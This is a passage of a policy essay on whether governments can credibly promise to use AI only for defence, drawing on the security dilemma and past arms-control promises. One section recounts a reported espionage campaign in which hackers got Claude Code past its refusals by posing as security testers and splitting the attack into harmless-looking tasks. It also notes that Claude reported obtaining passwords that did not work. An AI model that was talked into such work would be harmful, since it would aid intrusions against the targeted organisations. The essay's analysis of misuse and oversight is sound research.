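The effect on later open-weight models depends largely on what officials mean by "automatic licensing", the faster procedure that the ministry has promised for open-source AI. Colville asks whether it will amount to extra paperwork or a new form of control. If every applicant receives a licence, the government will have a list of the models that leave the country but will be unable to hold back a dangerous one. If officials can refuse, they will be able to stop a model at the last point when that is still possible. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing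 is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Concordia AI also doubts that the controls will end open weights. The draft does not make a licence depend on passing a safety test, so officials could use the new power to keep a valuable model from competitors and still let a hazardous one through.

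## Can a state's AI be used only for defence?

The draft export controls would let Beijing decide which AI leaves China. They would not limit what the Chinese army, intelligence services and police do with AI, and the rules on chatbots do not either. China addressed military use in its 2021 position paper, stating that AI should never be a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony. Whether a government can keep such a promise, and convince others that it is keeping it, depends on the technology as well as on its intentions.

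### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) pointed out that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma, and it can lead two governments that both want peace to arm against each other. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

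Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables: whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when a state can destroy a rival's army and take its land more easily than it can protect its own. Together the two variables produce four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
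|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defence from attack** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | States still alarm one another, but moderate forces can keep them safe |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually does. In 1914 Europe's governments thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they rushed to attack. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Governments planning to use AI in war could make a similar mistake.

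Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent a long time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Spain's Salvador de Madariaga thought whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that many weapons serve both purposes but thought some cases were clear. A state cannot use a fort to invade another country, and weapons that work only by surprise are almost always meant for attack.

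Even clearly defensive weapons may reveal little about a state's motives. Evan Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, all states have reason to choose defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts, and his foreign minister expected Central European countries to rethink their policies as a result, because France could no longer march into Germany to help them.

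### Three tests for AI

AI that searches for software flaws is hard to classify as offensive or defensive because it does much the same work whether the user wants to fix a program or break into it. It reads the code, looks for places where the program might fail, and tests them. The difference is what the user does next. An attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker depends on surprise, and it stops working on any computer whose owner installs a fix. By Jervis's test, keeping a flaw secret therefore suggests an offensive purpose, while sharing the fix suggests a defensive one.

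It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in this field. A developer can use it to find flaws before releasing a program, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the developer missed, and many users are slow to install fixes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it escaped detection. A large technology company may be able to respond as fast as such agents work, but a small hospital probably can't.

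Missile defence is easy to recognise but still alarms rivals. A nuclear-armed country deters attack by being able to strike back, so a shield that blocks its reply makes it less safe. Suppose that it has 300 missiles and its rival builds a shield able to stop 25. The shield is almost useless against all 300. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 270 of them on the ground, only 30 remain to fire back, and the shield reduces those to

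30 − 25 = 5.

For this reason Jervis classed the defence of cities against nuclear missiles as offensive. AI could make these defences more effective by helping to track missiles and tell warheads from decoys. The United States is planning a national missile shield called Golden Dome, and China has objected that it would upset the nuclear balance.

Surveillance can threaten other states in a similar way. AI that searches sensor data for submarines destroys nothing, but it could expose submarines that another country may rely on to survive a first strike. Jervis suggested that a peaceful state could give up hunting such submarines, although navies also need to find submarines that attack merchant ships. Cameras that watch a country's own streets pose no such threat abroad. A government could therefore keep a promise to every other state to use AI only for defence while using it against its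 own citizens.

### China's rule on software flaws

On 12 July 2021 three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on software flaws. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rules' stated purpose is to get flaws patched promptly, according to Susan Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). The rules also forbid anyone to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021). Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force.

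Such a rule could help defenders, because a ministry that knows about a flaw in power station software can warn the stations' operators. But a report made within 48 hours will often arrive before a fix exists, when the flaw is most useful to an attacker.

*Sleight of hand* (Dakota Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how the reports can reach Chinese intelligence. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC has its own database, whose partners can read reports submitted to the industry ministry. One partner is a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the spy agency that, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad. Another is Beijing Topsec, an army contractor with links to the hacking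 of the American health insurer Anthem.

This route gives spies access to the reports, but that does not prove they have used them in attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were exploiting a growing number of previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, although less than a year of data was available. The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso say the ministry almost certainly considers these flaws for use in attacks.

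The best evidence that a demonstrated flaw was later used in an attack predates the rules. A 2018 regulation required participants in Chinese hacking contests to report what they found to the government first, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In November 2018, at a contest called the Tianfu Cup, a researcher showed how to take control of an iPhone through a web page. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese operatives had used the method to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China, before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019.

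The Chinese government has also punished a company that reported a flaw to the software's maintainers first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not promptly telling the ministry too. A ministry that only wanted to protect Chinese networks might also have been annoyed, but the penalty taught companies to inform the ministry promptly as well as the people who could write the fix.

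The United States also keeps some flaws secret. Its National Security Agency used one in Microsoft Windows for years before an unknown group stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The following month, North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. But the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and it has no general power to make companies report every new flaw within 48 hours. The European Union requires companies to report a flaw to public authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting it.

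### Espionage with an American model

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself.

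Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

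People had approved each major step of the campaign, so it could comply with a promise to keep AI under human control while violating a promise to use it only for defence. The hackers' cover story also shows how hard it is to tell defensive use from offensive use. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and could monitor the accounts, yet the hackers began their campaign before the company detected them. A foreign government trying to check how another state uses AI would have much less information than Anthropic had.

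Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company did not explain how it had identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was unfamiliar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. His objection about evidence was reasonable, since outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its detection methods, but it also sells AI for cyber defence and benefits from appearing vigilant.

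Cyberattacks are likely to become harder to attribute. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that individuals could now carry out campaigns that had recently required teams of skilled hackers, so an attack's sophistication no longer suggests that a government was behind it. A state could more easily deny its own attacks and could also be blamed for someone else's.

Even a proven case of espionage would not clearly break China's 2021 promise, because spying does not start a war and nearly every large state does it. Preparing to sabotage another country's infrastructure comes closer to breaking it. American agencies say that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon hid in the networks of US power, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Such access depends on surprise and does nothing to protect Chinese networks, although Beijing might value it as a deterrent.

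China rejects the accusation. When a report said Chinese officials had hinted at responsibility in a private meeting, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin called it "complete disinformation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025). A month earlier, he had called the United States the world's "No.1 'hacking empire'" and cited two alleged American attacks on Chinese technology companies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals*, 2025). The United States does hack foreign networks, though that doesn't excuse China's hacking. Since 2018 the Pentagon has described operations inside foreign networks as a way to "defend forward".

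### What the Chinese army buys

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler argues that China's AI should be treated as a growing threat. Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the US State Department, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that takes no institutional position. He argues that the greatest risks come from China's political system, in which the party treats AI as a tool of control and competition. A 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist the intelligence services, and Remler thinks no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse the army.

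Purchasing records show that the Chinese army is buying AI from outside the traditional arms industry. Remler cites a CSET analysis of contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, which found that 70% of suppliers of AI-related work were newer vendors that reported no state ownership. The army is increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some units have begun using AI for intelligence. Remler considers these models good enough for analysis and planning but too immature for most weapons, partly because they need a lot of power and a fast connection that an enemy could jam.

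The purchases don't show whether the army means to defend or attack. Beihang University, which works closely with the military, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help swarms of drones respond to small, slow aircraft. Any army might want protection from enemy drones, but air defences can also cover an advance. Jervis gives the example of Egypt, which used them this way when it attacked Israel in 1973.

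The meaning of "defence" is also disputed. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent its permanent separation. Chinese leaders could therefore describe an invasion of Taiwan as defending China's sovereignty, while Taiwan and its supporters would call it a war of aggression. The 2021 position paper does not settle whose definition applies.

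China's 2023 statement against using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' affairs is easier to compare with its conduct. Remler describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, about a DeepSeek-powered system that drew up psychological profiles and ran tailored influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company's clients included the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. GoLaxy has denied the allegations. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Beijing could not call that campaign an internal matter, as it probably would with Taiwan.

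Beijing has replied to American accusations in general terms. In Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026), Lin called US officials' claims fabrications and said that Chinese companies strictly obeyed local laws abroad. This does not address Remler's point about whether those companies could refuse the army at home.

Remler's own method has a weakness, however. He wants to judge Chinese AI by what it can do, and by that standard almost any advanced AI threatens somebody. Governments have good reason to worry about a rival's capabilities, because they can observe these better than its intentions. But when both sides reason this way, they produce the arms race that Jervis described.

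### Policing as security

The Chinese government also uses AI against its own people and describes this as security. In Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from cameras, phones and identity checks to select people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that the app flagged lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, as suspicious.

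According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that November, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

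The Chinese government rejected that conclusion and says the camps were vocational training centres and its policies stopped terrorism. China had suffered terrorist attacks, including one in 2014 when attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. But a government that detains thousands of people in a week because a computer listed them is not detaining only suspected attackers.

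AI language models make surveillance cheaper and extend its reach. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a China-linked group had used its models to help build a tool for monitoring social media posts in Western countries and sending reports to Chinese security services, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found people linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali using Claude for surveillance. A state that monitors its critics abroad to protect its security at home creates a problem for other countries. Jervis described the same pattern in nineteenth-century Austria, whose leaders feared that revolutions abroad would spread and so claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states.

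### The United States under the same test

The United States makes no general promise to use AI only for defence. The 2023 version of its main rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it applies equally to a system that protects a base and one that helps invade a country.

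The department's AI strategy, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, calls for an "AI-first" military and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. It also requires AI contracts to include terms allowing "any lawful use". The strategy openly aims for dominance, whereas China's position paper warns against seeking absolute military advantage.

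The demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with Anthropic's conditions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

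Anthropic was able to refuse the military and challenge the government in court, which no Chinese company could expect to do. But the government's response gave other companies a reason to accept its terms. Anthropic's conditions also offered foreigners little. The surveillance limit protected Americans, and neither condition stopped the military from using Claude in an attack controlled by people. The day after Trump's order, the United States began bombing Iran. Claude reportedly helped select targets, and American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Remler. Trump said the aim was to defend Americans against imminent threats.

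A Chinese analyst who applied Remler's method to the United States would find advanced models in military use, a strategy of dominance and a government that had punished a company for setting limits. The analyst could reasonably conclude that American AI threatens China. American courts, voters and journalists can still challenge the government, but people in other countries cannot rely on them to do so.

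### What a large lead does to a promise

A large lead over rivals would worsen the commitment problem for a government that had sincerely promised to use AI only for defence, because it would change what the government stood to gain and lose. Let *G* be its expected gain from an attack, *C* the value of the trade and cooperation it would lose, and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. On a purely selfish calculation, it attacks when

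*G* > *C* + *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 30, *C* is 25 and *R* is 40. The government would gain 30 and lose 65 by attacking, so its promise is easy to keep. Then suppose it has a large lead in AI. An attack is more likely to succeed, so *G* rises to 50. The government needs foreign goods and expertise less, so *C* falls to 10, and its defences reduce *R* to 5. It would now gain 50 and lose 15 by attacking, even though its values have not changed. Jervis similarly wrote that a state with little to lose from a breakdown in cooperation leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior".

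AI could also remove a domestic restraint on rulers. They have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite security unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who can replace the people they depend on with obedient AI will no longer need their cooperation.

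Surveillance already shows how this might happen. Xinjiang's government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016 because its surveillance system still needed many people to run checkpoints and question suspects. Axios reports that in Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to create a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. One willing person could now do work that once needed a team of programmers, though not the work of 100,000 police officers.

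Human refusal was never a reliable safeguard. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. Advanced AI will still depend on engineers, technicians and chip factories, so some people will keep the power to refuse. But there may be far fewer of them, and a government could choose them for their loyalty.

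A company could build AI that refuses unlawful orders. This might be more reliable than human conscience, because every copy would refuse the same orders. But a government that controls the developer can make it remove the refusal, and the Pentagon's strategy already seeks models with no usage limits beyond those set by law. The protection is even weaker in a one-party state, where the ruling party can change the law.

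There are also reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would tempt a government to attack. A secure state has less to fear from its neighbours. Jervis notes that Britain, protected by the sea, took a calmer view of unrest in Europe after the Napoleonic Wars than Austria did. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But its stockpile was small for much of that time, and in a war it might have lost Western Europe to the Soviet army.

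A lead may also be too small or too short to matter. Chinese developers have often followed American ones within months, and an AI lead would not by itself stop a nuclear missile. To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to find its rival's submarines or build a working missile defence. For these reasons, a decisive lead is less likely. If a state gained one anyway, other countries would have only its promises and internal restraints to protect them.

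### Signs of a defensive programme

A state could signal defensive intent most clearly by sharing fixes for software flaws, including flaws in foreign products, as soon as they are ready. A state that planned attacks would lose flaws it could have exploited, while one that wanted only to protect itself would lose little.

A state could fake a commitment to defence by disclosing most of the software flaws its AI finds and keeping those most useful for attack. If the AI found 1,000 flaws and the state disclosed 950, it could report a 95% disclosure rate and still have 50 flaws to exploit. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but Reuters reported that the agency often used flaws before disclosing them. Disclosure dates therefore matter as much as totals, but a government can falsify dates too. In 2017 the security company Recorded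 Future found suspicious delays in when a database run by China's Ministry of State Security published serious flaws. The database's operators later changed the original publication dates, which hid the delays.

China's industry ministry could also stop sharing reports of new flaws with any body connected to the Ministry of State Security, the country's spy agency, until a fix was available. Outsiders could read the new rule and see that the agency's office was no longer on the list of partners. But officials could still pass on the reports informally, or the agency could put a front company on the list.

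Armies could publish their AI purchases and let companies refuse military work without punishment. Foreign analysts could then see whether a country was buying tools to protect its own networks or to attack others. But a government could move sensitive purchases into secret budgets, or give an offensive project a defensive name, as some states have done with biological weapons research. It could also let a few unimportant companies refuse while quietly compelling the ones it needed.

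A state would be more convincing if it gave up a capability that threatens a rival's deterrent. It might stop developing AI to track missile submarines, or accept a limit on its missile interceptors. Interceptors are large enough for other states to count, but a navy could continue the submarine research and call it ocean science, and a trained model is easy to hide.

A promise of human control can restrain a government only if the people in charge have the time and the right to refuse. Observers could look for laws that protect soldiers and officials who reject unlawful orders, and for cases in which someone rejected such an order and kept their job. A state could fake human control by employing a person to approve whatever the AI recommends. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people spent a few minutes on review after Claude had worked for hours, and their role was to help the attack succeed.

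A government could also withdraw its hackers from foreign power and water systems. The victims are best placed to notice, because they can search their own networks for hidden access. If they stop finding intruders, the hackers may have left or learned to hide better.

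## How have governments kept similar promises before?

A government can fake most signs of a defensive AI programme, and most promises about AI are too recent to judge by their results. But governments have made similar promises about germ weapons, missiles, hacking and surveillance, and in many cases outsiders eventually learned what happened. The seven cases below differ most in how well anyone could check the promises.

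| Promise or assurance | How others could check | What happened | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972: no biological weapons | No inspections | A huge secret programme | Defectors, then an admission in 1992 |
| United States, 1972: no biological weapons | No inspections | Arsenal destroyed; later defence projects of disputed legality | A newspaper, in 2001 |
| China and the United States, 2015: no hacking for commercial gain | Security companies and spies | Intrusions fell; US officials later alleged new thefts | Company reports and criminal charges |
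| China, 2015: no intention to militarise the Spratly Islands | Satellite photographs | Guns by 2016, long-range missiles in 2018 | Satellite photographs, but the meaning of the promise is disputed |
| United States, 2013: no knowing collection of data on millions of Americans | A secret court and committees of Congress | The statement was false | A leak |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1987: no land-based missiles of certain ranges | Inspectors at bases and factories | 2,692 missiles destroyed; a later Russian breach alleged | Inspections, then US intelligence |
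| South Africa, 1991: no nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Promise kept | The government's disclosure, which inspectors confirmed |

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, and its draft prohibited research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to the US Congress. The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect in March 1975.

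Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, spread across three ministries and Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of receiving the order.

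Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in autumn 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

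Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev, so he may not have known the full extent of the programme.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to abolish it. He then left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open the defence ministry's biological facilities to the Americans and British, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Foreign aid later gave outsiders access to many of the civilian sites, but three military laboratories were still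 closed to them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) reports that he and Raymond Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in their book on the programme. Russia may have kept part of the programme, or the laboratories may be less alarming than outsiders fear.

The United States destroyed its own stockpile in 1971 and 1972, also without inspectors, and Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme. But the American government had made its promise harder to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about germ and chemical weapons to Soviet intelligence. After the 1969 announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and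 the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that these lies did not cause the Soviet decision to cheat. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the book, the lies may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. A country that really had given up its germ weapons had no way to prove it.

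### Germ bombs built for defence

The Biological Weapons Convention permits research on defence, and in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed how far the United States had taken this permission. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) describes three projects. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, reportedly to show how easily others could do the same, and had produced only harmless substitutes for germ agents there. The CIA feared that a Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale abroad, so it had built and tested a model of the bomb without a fuse. The Pentagon also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, to test the American vaccine against it.

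The White House said the work was "fully in accordance" with the treaty, and the Pentagon pointed to its legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called this reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Different sources had already questioned the CIA's bomb project on three occasions between mid-1999 and early 2001, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* accepts that most biodefence work, such as developing detectors and filters, is harmless. It calls projects meant to assess a threat "less credibly defensive", because a researcher who wants to know what a weapon could do may have to make something close to one.

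These projects were tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and nobody has shown that they were meant for attack. But the American government was judging its own compliance. A few weeks before the news broke, it had rejected a proposed system for enforcing the treaty. The Pentagon said the system would make biodefence very hard. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if it had seen such work in another country. China's 2021 position paper on military AI makes an exception for "legitimate defense capabilities", which likewise leaves China to judge whether its own work qualifies.

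### Two statements in the Rose Garden

At a joint press conference with Xi Jinping at the White House on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "for commercial advantage" (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi confirmed the agreement, which did not forbid hacking for national security. The United States said it already did not hack for commercial gain, so the promise required more of China.

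China also had more to lose by refusing. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and in the summer of 2015 newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, and Beijing sent a senior official to negotiate.

The agreement provided for no inspections, but cybersecurity companies could count break-ins to business networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. The monthly number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters'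 *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

The promise can't have caused most of that decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made it. FireEye credited Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The company also saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. One gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company. Navigation software has both civilian and military uses, so outsiders could not tell whether this broke a promise about commercial theft.

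FireEye's count also relied largely on the company's own customers and investigations, so it would have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding, even if they attacked just as often.

American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company with reported links to the Ministry of State Security. Lawfare noted that some of the alleged hacking took place after September 2015. In December 2018 US Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced charges against two more men and said that their alleged activity violated China's commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). These are accusations by one party to the agreement, and the defendants have not stood trial. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well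 beyond the bounds" of the deal, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (Firstpost, *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement*).

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win goodwill while it moved the work from clumsy army hackers to more skilled spies. In that case, the promise would have been a lie. Or Beijing may have kept the promise while relations were good and dropped it once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, which would be a case of the commitment problem. FireEye's figures are consistent with both explanations.

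Xi's other statement that day was about the Spratly Islands, in a part of the South China Sea that several countries claim. China had built seven artificial islands there. Xi said the construction did not "target or impact any country" and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". Outsiders could easily check this using commercial satellite images. In December 2016 a Washington think tank published photographs that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns and short-range defences against missiles on all seven islands.

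The photographs did not settle whether Xi had broken his word. The Diplomat's *It's Official* (2016) maintained that he had. A rebuttal in the same magazine, *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016), pointed out that "does not intend" is weaker than "will not". Chinese officials had also said, both before and after the speech, that they would build facilities for "necessary defense". The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016) noted an apparent stumble by the interpreter in the White House transcript. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some critics added to the confusion by treating missiles on the Paracel Islands, which China has controlled since 1974, as a breach of a statement about the Spratlys.

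The rebuttal suggested a fair test, which is whether the weapons can threaten anyone at a distance. Guns that can hit only aircraft passing almost overhead cannot, but long-range missiles can, and China had not yet installed any. The U.S. Department of Defense (2019) reported that China placed anti-ship cruise missiles and long-range anti-aircraft missiles on the islands in 2018, and called this a violation of Xi's pledge. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department repeated the accusation that year. The accusation is sound by the test that China's defender proposed, though Beijing still called the weapons defensive. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest, but China did not remove the missiles.

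### A false answer to the Senate

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and when Wyden pressed him, he answered "not wittingly", according to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*. Wyden says he had sent Clapper the question a day in advance (Vermont Public's *Clapper Apologizes for Answer on NSA's Data Collection* (2013)).

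That June, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including who had called whom and for how long. Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer.

Unlike the Soviet germ programme, this one had independent overseers. A secret court had approved it, and the intelligence committees of Congress knew about it. Clapper's staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, according to Benton's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for 'erroneous' statement to Congress*. But secrecy rules prevented Wyden from telling the public that the answer was false, so voters found out only after somebody broke the law to reveal the programme.

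American institutions did much more once the programme was public. In January 2014 an independent oversight board concluded that the programme had no valid legal basis, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful* (2014). Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Moalin* that the programme had violated the surveillance law. Officials had told Congress that the programme helped them catch Basaaly Moalin, who was convicted of sending money to Somali militants. The judges read the secret file and found that the government had not needed the phone records to justify tapping his calls.

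Officials in a democracy misled their own legislature about a secret programme, and democratic institutions corrected them. The correction benefited Americans more than foreigners, because the NSA kept intercepting foreigners' communications under a different law.

### Missiles and bombs under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other how many it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check this information and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also return at short notice.

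Lists alone could not verify that the Soviet Union had stopped making the SS-20, which the treaty banned. Its first stage looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, so a factory said to be making SS-25s could have been making SS-20s. Under the treaty, American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, using equipment that could show what was inside a missile's container. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah.

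By the deadline in mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But in 1990 East Germany revealed that it had some of the banned Soviet SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had handed over before signing the treaty and had not declared.

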